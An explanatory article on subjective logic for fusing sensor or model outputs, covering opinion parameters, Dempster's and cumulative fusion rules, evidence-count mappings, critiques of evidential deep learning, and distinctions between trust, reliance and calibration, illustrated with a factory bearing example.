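# Subjective logic for fusing the outputs of several sensors or agents, and its effect on human trust

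## Opinions, fusion, and what it means to improve trust

Subjective logic is a calculus for reasoning with probabilities that rest on incomplete evidence. A source, which may be a sensor, a computer program or a person, supplies an "opinion" about a proposition. The opinion assigns part of one unit of belief to the proposition and part to its negation, and leaves the rest uncommitted. A source with little evidence can leave most of the unit uncommitted. Fusion rules are formulas that combine several opinions into one. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) lists a sensor in an autonomous vehicle and information in a court case as typical sources.

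The computer scientist Audun Jøsang devised subjective logic in the 1990s. In *Subjective Logic* (2016), he recommends it for decision support, arguing that it leaves decision makers better informed about how much confidence an assessment deserves. This claim is partly about mathematics and partly about people, and the two parts need different kinds of evidence.

For example, three sensors in a factory might measure the vibration, temperature and sound of one bearing, the part that supports a turning shaft. Software turns each sensor's readings into an opinion on the proposition "this bearing has worn out". A user sees the result and must decide whether to stop the production line.

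| Sensor | Belief (b) | Disbelief (d) | Uncertainty (u) | Base rate (a) | Projected probability (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, vibration | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A2, temperature | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| A3, sound | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

### The parts of an opinion

Belief is the share of the unit assigned to the proposition being true, disbelief is the share assigned to its being false, and uncertainty is the share left unassigned for lack of evidence. The three always sum to 1. The base rate is the probability one would assign to the proposition before seeing any specific evidence, for instance the proportion of bearings of this type found to be worn at inspection.

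The projected probability is the single probability that an opinion implies. It adds to the belief a part of the uncertainty, in proportion to the base rate:

P = b + a·u

This gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40 for the vibration sensor, 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 for the temperature sensor, and 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80 for the sound sensor.

The base rate of 0.5 was chosen for convenience, but it affects the probabilities considerably. If maintenance records showed that only one bearing in twenty is worn at any given time, a would be 0.05, and the same sensor opinions would imply probabilities of 0.13, 0.42 and 0.71. The vibration sensor's probability would drop by 0.27 and the sound sensor's by only 0.09, because the base rate affects only the uncommitted part of each opinion.

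An opinion with u = 1, called a vacuous opinion, carries no evidence, so its projected probability is just the base rate. When u = 0, the base rate has no effect, and the opinion behaves like an ordinary probability. This is called a dogmatic opinion. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), argues that dogmatic opinions are, strictly speaking, defensible only in idealised, hypothetical situations. The book explains that u = 0 corresponds to an infinite amount of evidence, whereas real evidence is always finite. On that view, software that reports u = 0 for a real sensor overstates the evidence.

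In subjective logic, uncertainty (u) measures a lack of confidence in a probability estimate, not the randomness of the outcome. Jøsang contrasts a fair coin with a stranger in the street who might have some medical condition. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The estimate for the coin deserves high confidence, so u is low, even though the next toss is completely unpredictable. Before anyone tests the stranger, the right opinion about the condition is vacuous.

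An opinion is usually drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle whose corners stand for complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. With the uncertainty corner at the top, the point's height gives its u. Dogmatic opinions lie on the bottom edge, which also serves as a probability scale from 0 to 1. To find the projected probability P, one draws a line from the top corner to the base rate a on the bottom edge, then a parallel line down from the opinion. The second line meets the edge at P. When a = 0.5, both lines are vertical, so the three sensor opinions project straight down to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. The vibration sensor's point is well over halfway up the triangle, while the sound sensor's is close to the bottom edge and towards the belief corner.

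The scheme also handles questions with more than two possible outcomes. Each outcome x has its own belief b(x) and base rate a(x), but all outcomes share a single uncertainty u. The beliefs and u sum to 1, as do the base rates. The projected probability of each outcome is P(x) = b(x) + a(x)·u. If the software distinguished between a sound, a worn and a misaligned bearing, it might assign these outcomes beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving u at 0.4. With equal base rates of one third, the probabilities would be about 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23.

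A further extension, the hyper-opinion, can assign belief to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Van der Heijden and colleagues illustrate it with a die that has coloured faces and an observer who cannot tell red from green. Splitting the observer's belief equally between the two colours would imply that they come up equally often, which the observer has no grounds to claim. Similarly, a vibration sensor that responds the same way to wear and misalignment gives no grounds for dividing belief between them.

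### What a single probability hides

Two opinions on the bearing, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), both project to P = 0.5, again with a base rate of 0.5. The first, with u = 0.10, reflects a fair amount of evidence that splits evenly, while the second, with u = 0.90, reflects almost no evidence. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call conflicting belief "dissonance" and missing evidence "vacuity".

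A user who sees only "50 per cent" cannot tell an opinion based on plenty of evidence from one based on almost none. If there is almost no evidence, one more reading could change the opinion a lot, which is a reason to get it before touching the line. Waiting gains little when the opinion is well evidenced, because another reading would barely change it.

Some evidence suggests that people care about this difference. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under standard expected utility theory these choices are inconsistent, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

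Jøsang rewrites the bets as opinions. Red becomes (1/3, 2/3, 0) with a base rate of 1/3, and black becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3) with a base rate of 1/2. Both have P = 1/3, but only the bet on black contains uncertainty. In the other pair, both bets have P = 2/3, and again only one contains uncertainty. The usual choices no longer look paradoxical if people prefer the less uncertain bet whenever the probabilities are equal. Jøsang therefore ranks opinions first by projected probability, then by lower uncertainty.

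This ranking describes the choices well, but it is a weak argument that they are rational, because it takes its preference for lower uncertainty from Ellsberg's findings. It also uses uncertainty only to break ties. A bet with a slightly higher projected probability ranks above its rival however little evidence supports it, which seems a poor guide for someone about to halt a factory.

### Where the calculus came from

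The idea of leaving belief uncommitted is older than subjective logic. In the 1960s the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed a model of upper and lower probabilities, which Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory of "belief functions" in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Ordinary probability requires the probabilities of all the separate possibilities to add up to one. Shafer's theory drops that requirement and lets an analyst assign belief to a set of possibilities as a whole. Belief assigned to the set of all possibilities expresses ignorance.

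Jøsang came to subjective logic from computer security. In 1996, as a doctoral student from Norway visiting Queensland, he needed a formal representation of trust, found no adequate model in the literature and defined his own. His University of Oslo publication list includes *Artificial Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, from a 1997 workshop in Perth. He set out the theory at length in the 2001 article, and in the 2016 book he harmonised the notation of two decades of papers and corrected some of their formulas.

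Jøsang concedes in the 2001 article that the triple (b, d, u) by itself adds nothing to Shafer's theory. The main addition is the base rate. In 2001 Jøsang called it "relative atomicity" and calculated it by counting, so one possibility out of four had a value of 1/4. In the book it is a prior probability, which can come from data such as maintenance records. Given a base rate, every opinion yields a definite probability, and every opinion with some uncertainty also corresponds to an amount of evidence for and against the proposition. The calculus also records who holds each opinion, which Jøsang needed for reasoning about trust.

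Even sympathisers question how well founded subjective logic is. In his foreword to Jøsang's book, Lance Kaplan sides with the Bayesians, who hold that ordinary probability theory can handle conflicting information without an extension such as subjective logic. He objects that advocates of belief theories justify them with anecdotal examples, whereas Bayesian methods can be checked by simulation. In 2016 he knew of no statistical verification of any belief theory, but he thought subjective logic could be justified statistically as a fast approximation to Bayesian reasoning about uncertain probabilities.

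Kaplan's complaint is a good reason to ask three questions separately, since a yes to one does not settle the others. The questions are whether the formulas follow from their stated assumptions, whether the fused opinions match what happens to real bearings, and whether users make better decisions when they see those opinions.

### Dempster's rule

The oldest way to fuse belief functions is Dempster's rule, and later fusion rules mostly define themselves against it. For a yes-or-no proposition it works as follows. Take two sources with opinions (b₁, d₁, u₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂), and multiply each part of one by each part of the other. This gives nine products. Where both parts favour the proposition, or one favours it and the other is uncommitted, the product counts as belief. Disbelief collects its products in the same way. The product of the two uncertainties stays uncommitted. The remaining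 two products pair belief with disbelief, and the rule discards them as contradictory. Their sum, K, measures the conflict between the sources. Dividing everything else by 1 − K brings the total back to 1:

K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)

d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

For the temperature and sound sensors, K = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.18. The fused opinion is about (0.78, 0.12, 0.10). With a base rate of 0.5, its projected probability is 0.83, which is higher than either sensor gives alone. Adding the vibration sensor, which weakly supports the opposite conclusion, changes the fused opinion to about (0.74, 0.18, 0.08) and lowers the projected probability to 0.78. The result is the same whatever order the sensors are combined in.

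Dempster's rule takes no account of base rates, as van der Heijden and colleagues point out, so subjective logic has to supply one separately for the fused opinion. The rule also reduces uncertainty very fast. In Jøsang's example, two witnesses both hold the opinion (0.90, 0.00, 0.10). Dempster's rule fuses these into (0.99, 0.00, 0.01), while Jøsang's own rule, which adds up the evidence behind the two opinions, gives a belief of 0.947 and an uncertainty of 0.053. If an opinion represents a quantity of evidence, Jøsang's result is the right one, because each witness's opinion corresponds to 18 supporting observations, and an uncertainty of 0.01 would require 198 observations rather than their combined 36. This argument doesn't apply if opinions are interpreted differently.

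The same inputs can produce noticeably different levels of confidence under different fusion rules. A user in the factory would see only the fused result.

### What would count as better trust

Designers often say they want a display to "improve trust". The phrase can mean at least four things, and a display can improve one while damaging another.

Reported trust is the trust users say they have when asked, usually on a questionnaire. Lee and See's widely used review, *Trust in automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude: someone who is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome expects an agent to further their goals. The agent can be a machine or a person.

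Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A user in the factory could think the sensors are unreliable but still stop the line on the system's advice because company rules require it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, reports that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance.

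Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so it is high when the output is likely to be right and low when it is not. Lee and See describe failures from both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts the fused output to about the same moderate degree whether its uncertainty u is 0.08 or 0.80 has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

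Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, measured by accuracy or by cost. Cost can matter more than accuracy, since two users who are right equally often may make very different mistakes. For example, one may stop the line for healthy bearings while the other lets worn bearings run until the shaft breaks.

Higher trust is not an improvement in itself. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fused output is right in 60 cases out of 100, and an experienced user working alone is right in 70. A new display raises the user's trust so much that they follow the output every time. Trust and reliance both rise, but correct decisions fall from 70 to 60. If the output had been right in 90 cases, the same increase in trust would have raised correct decisions to 90.

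Now suppose the 60 correct outputs are unevenly spread. The output is right in 45 of the 50 cases where the fused uncertainty u is low, and in only 15 of the other 50. A user who follows the system when u is low and relies on personal judgement otherwise gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, assuming that this judgement is equally good in both halves. This beats both blind reliance and no reliance, although the user follows the system only half the time and might well report middling trust in it. This is the best case for showing people u, but it works only if outputs with low u are more likely to be correct.

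Wischnewski and colleagues applied the same principle when selecting studies. They excluded experiments that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate without knowing how capable the system actually was.

Another ambiguity is that "trust" is a technical term in subjective logic, because Jøsang began with a model of trust. There it means an opinion about a source. In Jøsang's courtroom example, a judge holds three such opinions, each on the proposition that a particular witness is reliable and will tell the truth. The judge trusts the first witness, (0.90, 0.00, 0.10), distrusts the second, (0.00, 0.90, 0.10), and knows next to nothing about the third, (0.10, 0.00, 0.90).

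In the factory, an engineer might give the vibration sensor a low trust value because its mounting has come loose. This value is an input to a formula, and the person deciding whether to stop the line may never see it. Lowering it can rightly increase the user's trust in the system, because a system that assigns little trust to a faulty sensor when it fuses the outputs deserves more trust than one that treats all three sensors alike.

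## Turning sensor readings and model outputs into opinions

The factory example gave the opinions about the bearing without deriving them. In a real system, someone has to derive them from readings, past records, human labels or model outputs. The fusion rules then use the resulting numbers without checking them.

### From evidence counts to opinions

The standard method starts from two evidence counts: r, the amount of evidence for the proposition, and s, the amount against it. A constant called the prior weight, W, fixes how much evidence it takes to reduce uncertainty. The opinion is then:

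b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

Suppose a vibration sensor has given 8 readings for wear and 2 against. With W = 2, every denominator is 12 and the opinion is (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). At a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.75. Inverting the formulas gives r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u, so the sound sensor's opinion in the earlier table, (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), corresponds to 7 observations for wear and 1 against.

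Behind each such opinion lies a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is for an unknown probability. (Jøsang changed the mapping over the years, which critics have held against it.) The curve has two parameters:

α = r + a·W

β = s + (1 − a)·W

W therefore acts as a number of imaginary observations, split between the two sides according to the base rate. In the example, α = 9 and β = 3, and the mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is again 0.75. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) also gives the variance of the curve, P(1 − P)/(r + s + W + 1). The standard deviation is 0.12 for these ten readings and would be about 0.01 for a thousand readings in the same proportion.

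The usual choice of W = 2 has a simple justification. With a base rate of 0.5 and no evidence, both parameters equal 1 and the curve is flat, so every probability starts out equally plausible. Other values are legitimate, but they change the answer:

| Evidence (r, s) | W | b | d | u | P if a = 0.5 | P if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
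| 8, 2 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.425 |
| 80, 20 | 2 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 | 0.785 |
| 800, 200 | 2 | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

Raising W to 10 triples the uncertainty, even though the sensor's readings are unchanged. With a base rate of 0.05, it also lowers the projected probability from well above 0.5 to below 0.5.

Moving the base rate from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers P by 0.45·u. With W = 2, the drop is 0.075 after ten readings, 0.009 after a hundred, and less than 0.001 after a thousand. The base rate always has some effect while the evidence is finite, but it will rarely change a decision once the number of readings reaches fifty times W.

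For a question with K possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. Each outcome x has its own count r(x), and the formulas have the same form: b(x) = r(x)/(R + W) and u = W/(R + W), where R is the sum of the counts. Van der Heijden and colleagues set W to 2, while Kaplan and colleagues set it to K so that the starting distribution is flat. The two conventions agree when there are two outcomes, but with ten outcomes and 40 observations that all favour one of them, u is 0.05 under the first and 0.20 under the second. Anyone who fuses opinions from two pieces of software needs to know which convention each one follows.

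### What u captures and what it misses

For the fair coin in the earlier example, 500 heads in a thousand tosses map to the opinion (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) that the next toss will be heads. The uncertainty u is close to zero, although the outcome of that toss is still unpredictable.

Jøsang and colleagues also put figures on vacuity and dissonance. Vacuity is simply u. Dissonance measures how evenly the committed belief divides between incompatible outcomes. For a yes-or-no proposition their formula reduces to twice the smaller of b and d, so the coin has a dissonance of 0.998 and the sensor with ten readings 0.333. For more outcomes the full formula is:

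dissonance = Σᵢ b(xᵢ) · [Σⱼ b(xⱼ)·Bal(xⱼ, xᵢ)] / [Σⱼ b(xⱼ)], with j ≠ i

Bal(xⱼ, xᵢ) = 1 − |b(xⱼ) − b(xᵢ)| / (b(xⱼ) + b(xᵢ))

The balance term, Bal, is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one is zero. The earlier opinion on whether a bearing is sound, worn or misaligned, with beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, has a dissonance of 0.42 and a vacuity of 0.40. Conflicting evidence and missing evidence therefore contribute about equally to the poor answer.

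More readings reduce vacuity but may leave dissonance unchanged. Jøsang and colleagues mention several possible causes of conflicting observations, including a faulty sensor, deliberate manipulation and a real change in the situation between observations. The dissonance figure doesn't show which of these is the cause, so someone still has to investigate.

Neither measure accounts for the quality of the evidence. A sensor that has slipped on its mounting can produce a thousand wrong readings, which together give a very low u. Old evidence causes a similar problem. If evidence never decays, vacuity can only fall over time, as the same authors point out, so readings from before an overhaul will keep u low until someone removes them or reduces their weight.

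It is also easy to mistake the Beta mapping's estimate for the probability that the bearing is worn. The mapping treats readings like coin tosses and estimates how often this sensor will signal wear on this bearing, whereas the bearing is either worn or not. Suppose each reading is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule turns eight readings for wear and two against into odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, that the bearing is worn. The Beta mapping turns the same readings into a projected probability of 0.75, or odds of only 3 to 1. Both calculations are correct for the quantities they estimate. The mapping fits the user's question better when each count is a separate past case.

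### Track records, labels and ratings

A maintenance record can supply such cases. If mechanics opened ten earlier bearings that showed the same vibration pattern and found eight worn, then (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) is a reasonable opinion about whether the next bearing with that pattern is worn. This assumes that the old cases resemble the new one and are independent of each other. However, someone must determine whether each past bearing was worn, and a well-run factory may have few worn bearings on record.

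When the truth is unknown, people's labels can be used in its place. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 50 online workers each sorted into ten classes. For each photograph, they took the majority label as the reference and counted the workers who agreed with it as r and the others as s. If 46 workers agree and 4 disagree, the opinion with W = 2 is (0.885, 0.077, 0.038). Average uncertainty was 0.04 with all 50 labels per photograph, and rose to 0.09, 0.17 and 0.29 when the researchers kept only 20, 10 and 5.

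Those averages follow from the formula, because u depends only on the number of labels. The researchers also report a perfect correlation between disbelief and disagreement among workers, but they calculated both from the same votes. The opinion measures agreement with the majority, so if a blurred photograph of a cat looks like a dog to nearly everyone, the opinion will strongly support "dog". Ouattara and colleagues caution that a large number of labels may inflate confidence.

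People can also rate their own certainty, in words or on a scale. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) allows any conversion of such a rating into a value of u between 0 and 1, and assigns the remaining 1 − u to the label the person chose. If an inspector is "fairly sure" that a bearing is worn, and the designer converts that phrase to u = 0.3, the opinion is (0.7, 0, 0.3). With W = 2, this corresponds to 4.7 supporting observations. If the designer converted the same phrase to u = 0.1, it would correspond to 18, even though the evidence about the bearing would be the same.

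The two methods also give different results when a person gives a label but no rating. Counting the label as one observation yields (0.333, 0, 0.667). Vasilakes and colleagues assume perfect confidence and reliability when that information is missing, which yields the dogmatic opinion (1, 0, 0). The first treatment is much safer for fusion because a dogmatic opinion implies infinite evidence, which a single label hardly provides.

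In simulations with ten annotators and five classes, their encoding recovered the true distribution of labels better than majority voting or simple averaging. But the simulation generated the annotators' errors from confidence and reliability, the same two quantities the encoding takes as inputs. The researchers knew of no real dataset that contained all the kinds of uncertainty they model. Their conversion to a Dirichlet distribution also uses W = 2 for the evidence but W = K for the prior. With five classes, a belief of 0.8 in one class and u = 0.2, the distribution's mean for that class is 0.69, while the opinion's projected probability is 0.84.

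### Neural networks that output evidence

A neural network that classifies images normally ends in a softmax function, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax cannot express a lack of evidence. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) illustrates the problem by gradually rotating a handwritten "1". A standard network misclassifies it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees of rotation and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, assigning high probability to the wrong digits.

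Their remedy, evidential deep learning, trains the network to output an opinion. Lance Kaplan, who wrote the sceptical foreword to Jøsang's book, is one of its inventors. The method works as follows:

1. A function whose outputs cannot be negative replaces softmax. The network's output for class k becomes that class's evidence, eₖ.
2. Adding 1 to each eₖ gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, αₖ = eₖ + 1, whose sum is S.
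3. The opinion is bₖ = eₖ/S and u = K/S, and the probability of class k is pₖ = αₖ/S. This is the count mapping with W = K and equal base rates.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. For each class, the loss adds the squared error (yₖ − pₖ)² to the variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1), where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
5. A penalty pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. It measures the distance from a flat Dirichlet distribution after removing the evidence for the correct class. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle too early on having no evidence for anything.

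With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, S = 50. The belief in that class is 0.8, the uncertainty u is 0.2 and the probability is 0.82. On the rotated digit, uncertainty rises sharply after about 50 degrees, as the inventors intended. They also reported that the method was much better than the best Bayesian neural networks of the time at recognising inputs unlike the training data.

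In a maintenance record, "evidence" of 40 means forty cases, but in the network it is an output that happened to reduce the loss. If 40 is the evidence for the correct class, raising it to 400 cuts the loss in step 4 from about 0.042 to 0.0006 and leaves the penalty in step 5 unchanged. Training therefore favors the larger figure even though there is no new data.

### Does the network's u measure missing knowledge?

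Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a network's opinion should represent the amount of nearby training data in each class. An input surrounded by examples of one class should get high belief in that class and low u. An input on the boundary between two well-populated classes should get belief of about 0.5 in each and also low u. Only an input far from all the training data should get high u.

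Critics have shown that evidential networks do not meet this standard. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a broad family of these methods trains the network towards a fixed target. For the most common versions, the target's total evidence is 1/λ, where λ is the weight the designer gives the penalty. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the target is 100 units of evidence, so u is 10/110, or 0.09, whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million. In their experiments, accuracy rose as the training set grew, but average epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data should reduce, barely changed. Bengs and colleagues raised the same concern in 2022. Shen and colleagues consider the proofs in that work erroneous, but their own result does not depend on them.

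Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* by drawing 100 training sets from a known source and training an ordinary network on each. They used the spread of the networks' predictions as the standard for how uncertain such a network should be. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this spread, especially where there was no training data, and it depended on the strength of the penalty. The researchers describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples, a total that the designer fixes.

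Nis Meinert, a critic of evidential deep learning and co-author of that second study, has also defended it, with other colleagues, as a useful heuristic that nobody should treat as exact measurement. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, take this view of their own system, which predicts clicks on search results. They show that their training objective can, in theory, push all the probability onto a single point, as the critics say, but they still use the method. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as a deliberate design choice.

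This defence is partly convincing, because a system can pick out unfamiliar inputs as long as it gives them higher u than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this explains the method's good results on such tasks. But some of those results were inflated. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, re-examined tests on a language model fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. The published code assumed five answer options for some of the unfamiliar question sets, although nearly all their questions had four. Since u = K/S, the extra option raised u for the unfamiliar questions. On one set, correcting the error lowered the chance that an unfamiliar question received a higher u than a familiar one from 0.855 to 0.546, where guessing would give 0.5. On mathematics questions, which differed more from the training material, the corrected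 figure was still 0.918.

Even a perfect ranking would not be enough for fusion, because the rules that combine evidence use the actual value of u. Suppose a sensor's opinion rests on ten real cases, while a designer's choice of λ gives the network a target of 1,000 units of evidence. Under a rule that adds evidence, the network's opinion would far outweigh the sensor's, and changing λ would shift their relative weights even if neither source had new information.

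Several groups have proposed fixes. Shen and colleagues train many networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gave better uncertainty estimates but took more computation. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, confirm by another derivation that a tuning parameter fixes u in the standard method. They replace that parameter with the size of the training set multiplied by the estimated density of training data around the input. The product works as a count of nearby examples, which is very close to what Kaplan and colleagues asked for. However, the count is only as good as the density estimate, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier methods built on density models could perform poorly even with moderately complex inputs. *Variational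 Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) assumes a minimum level of u, which caps total evidence and so limits overconfidence, but doesn't turn the output into a count.

By 2026 the theoretical criticism had largely prevailed. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that the method is unsuitable for measuring missing knowledge, and *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) objects that methods of this type lack principled foundations. Practice has changed less. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for machine learning with uncertainty, still includes evidential deep learning and uses K/S as its measure of missing knowledge. A designer who wants to fuse a network's output with other sources should treat K/S as a score to be checked against real outcomes.

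### Common errors

Choosing u first and deriving the evidence from it produces invented counts, with or without a neural network. Ouattara and colleagues describe a variant of their method that fixes u in advance and divides the remainder in proportion to the labels. With u = 0.05 and W = 2, the opinion corresponds to 38 observations, whether there were three labels or three hundred. Recording the raw counts alongside each opinion makes this error easy to spot.

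Another mistake is to read a model's confidence score as belief. If a classifier gives a bearing a score of 0.9 for "worn", writing this as (0.9, 0.1, 0) makes it a dogmatic opinion, with infinite evidence behind it. Writing it as (0.9, 0, 0.1) is no better, because that represents 18 observations in favour and none against. It is sounder to use the score only to select earlier cases with scores close to 0.9. If 35 out of 50 such bearings proved to be worn, the opinion is (0.673, 0.288, 0.038), with a projected probability of 0.69 at a base rate of 0.5.

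Finally, software can count one event many times. Suppose a dropped tool strikes the bearing's housing, and a sensor that takes a thousand samples a second records 800 samples above its threshold for wear and 200 below. Counting each sample separately gives the opinion (0.798, 0.200, 0.002). Counting them all as a single event in favour of wear gives (0.333, 0, 0.667), which still overstates the evidence, because a dropped tool isn't a sign of wear. Counting events instead of samples mostly prevents this overcounting, but someone has to decide where one event ends and the next begins, and gradual wear has no obvious boundaries.

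## Fusing sources whose evidence is independent

The user in the factory has three opinions about one bearing and needs a single answer. If each opinion is based on separate evidence, the simplest approach is to pool the evidence. Cumulative fusion converts each opinion back into evidence counts, adds the counts, and converts the totals into a new opinion.

Jøsang's *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* derives the rule for two observers who watch the same process over separate periods, such as two sensors that check parts from one production line at different times. Adding their counts gives what a single observer would have recorded over both periods. Independence requires at least that no two sources count the same observation. If two sources do, the rule counts it twice and the fused uncertainty is too low.

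### Adding the evidence

With a prior weight W of 2, the formulas r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u turn the three sensor opinions into these counts:

| Sensor | Opinion (b, d, u) | r, for wear | s, against wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, vibration | (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| A2, temperature | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| A3, sound | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 9.33 | 3.00 |

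The totals plus W come to 14.33, so the fused opinion is:

b = 9.33 / 14.33 = 0.651

d = 3.00 / 14.33 = 0.209

u = 2.00 / 14.33 = 0.140

With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.651 + 0.5 × 0.140 = 0.721. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the same figures for these inputs.

The sound sensor supplies 8 of the 12.33 units of evidence, so it has by far the most influence. Without the vibration sensor, the other two would fuse to (0.692, 0.154, 0.154), with a probability of 0.769. Adding the vibration sensor, whose evidence points the other way, lowers the probability to 0.721 and u from 0.154 to 0.140. The fall in u is correct, because u is defined by the amount of evidence, including contrary evidence. But a user would be wrong to take it as a sign that the sensors are converging.

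The calculation includes the prior only once, so the Beta curve for the fused opinion has α = 9.33 + 1 and β = 3 + 1, with a mean of 0.721. Adding the parameters of the three sensors' own curves would include the prior three times and give a mean of 0.673.

Software doesn't need to calculate the counts explicitly. For two sources, the pooled count for the proposition is:

r = W·b₁/u₁ + W·b₂/u₂ = W·(b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁u₂)

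The count against it has the same form, with d in place of b. Since b + d = 1 − u for each source, the two counts and W add up to:

r + s + W = W·(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) / (u₁u₂)

Dividing r, s and W by this sum gives the two-source formula:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / κ

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / κ

u = u₁u₂ / κ

κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

For the temperature and sound sensors, κ = 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.52 and b = (0.08 + 0.28) / 0.52 = 0.692, as before. Fusing that result with the vibration sensor gives (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) again. The order of fusion makes no difference because fusion adds the evidence counts. A vacuous opinion adds zero to both counts and leaves the result unchanged.

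### Where the prior weight cancels

W appears in every term of the derivation but cancels at the end. With the three sensor opinions fixed, raising W from 2 to 10 makes every count five times as large but leaves the fused opinion at (0.651, 0.209, 0.140). Jøsang takes this as a sign that the rule rests on classical statistics and doesn't depend on arbitrary choices.

That is true only of the fusion step; W still matters when readings are turned into opinions. Suppose two sensors have each given 8 readings for wear and 2 against. With W = 2 throughout, their opinions fuse to (0.727, 0.182, 0.091). With W = 10 throughout, they fuse to (0.533, 0.133, 0.333).

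Mixing the two conventions is worse, because the error isn't visible in the output. If one sensor's software uses W = 2 and the other's uses W = 10, identical sets of ten readings become (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and (0.400, 0.100, 0.500). The formula then returns (0.686, 0.171, 0.143), which in effect counts the second sensor's ten readings as two. Passing raw counts between programs avoids this.

### Sources that report no uncertainty

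No finite amount of evidence can change a dogmatic opinion. Setting u₁ = 0 in the two-source formula makes κ equal to u₂, which cancels and leaves b = b₁ and d = d₁.

Suppose a designer adds a camera to the factory and writes its classifier's score of 0.9 as (0.9, 0.1, 0). The fused opinion is then (0.9, 0.1, 0), whatever the three sensors report and however many more like them are added. Replacing the zero uncertainty with a small number helps very little. At u = 0.01, the camera's opinion becomes (0.891, 0.099, 0.010), which corresponds to 198 observations compared with the sensors' 12.33, and the fused belief is still 0.883.

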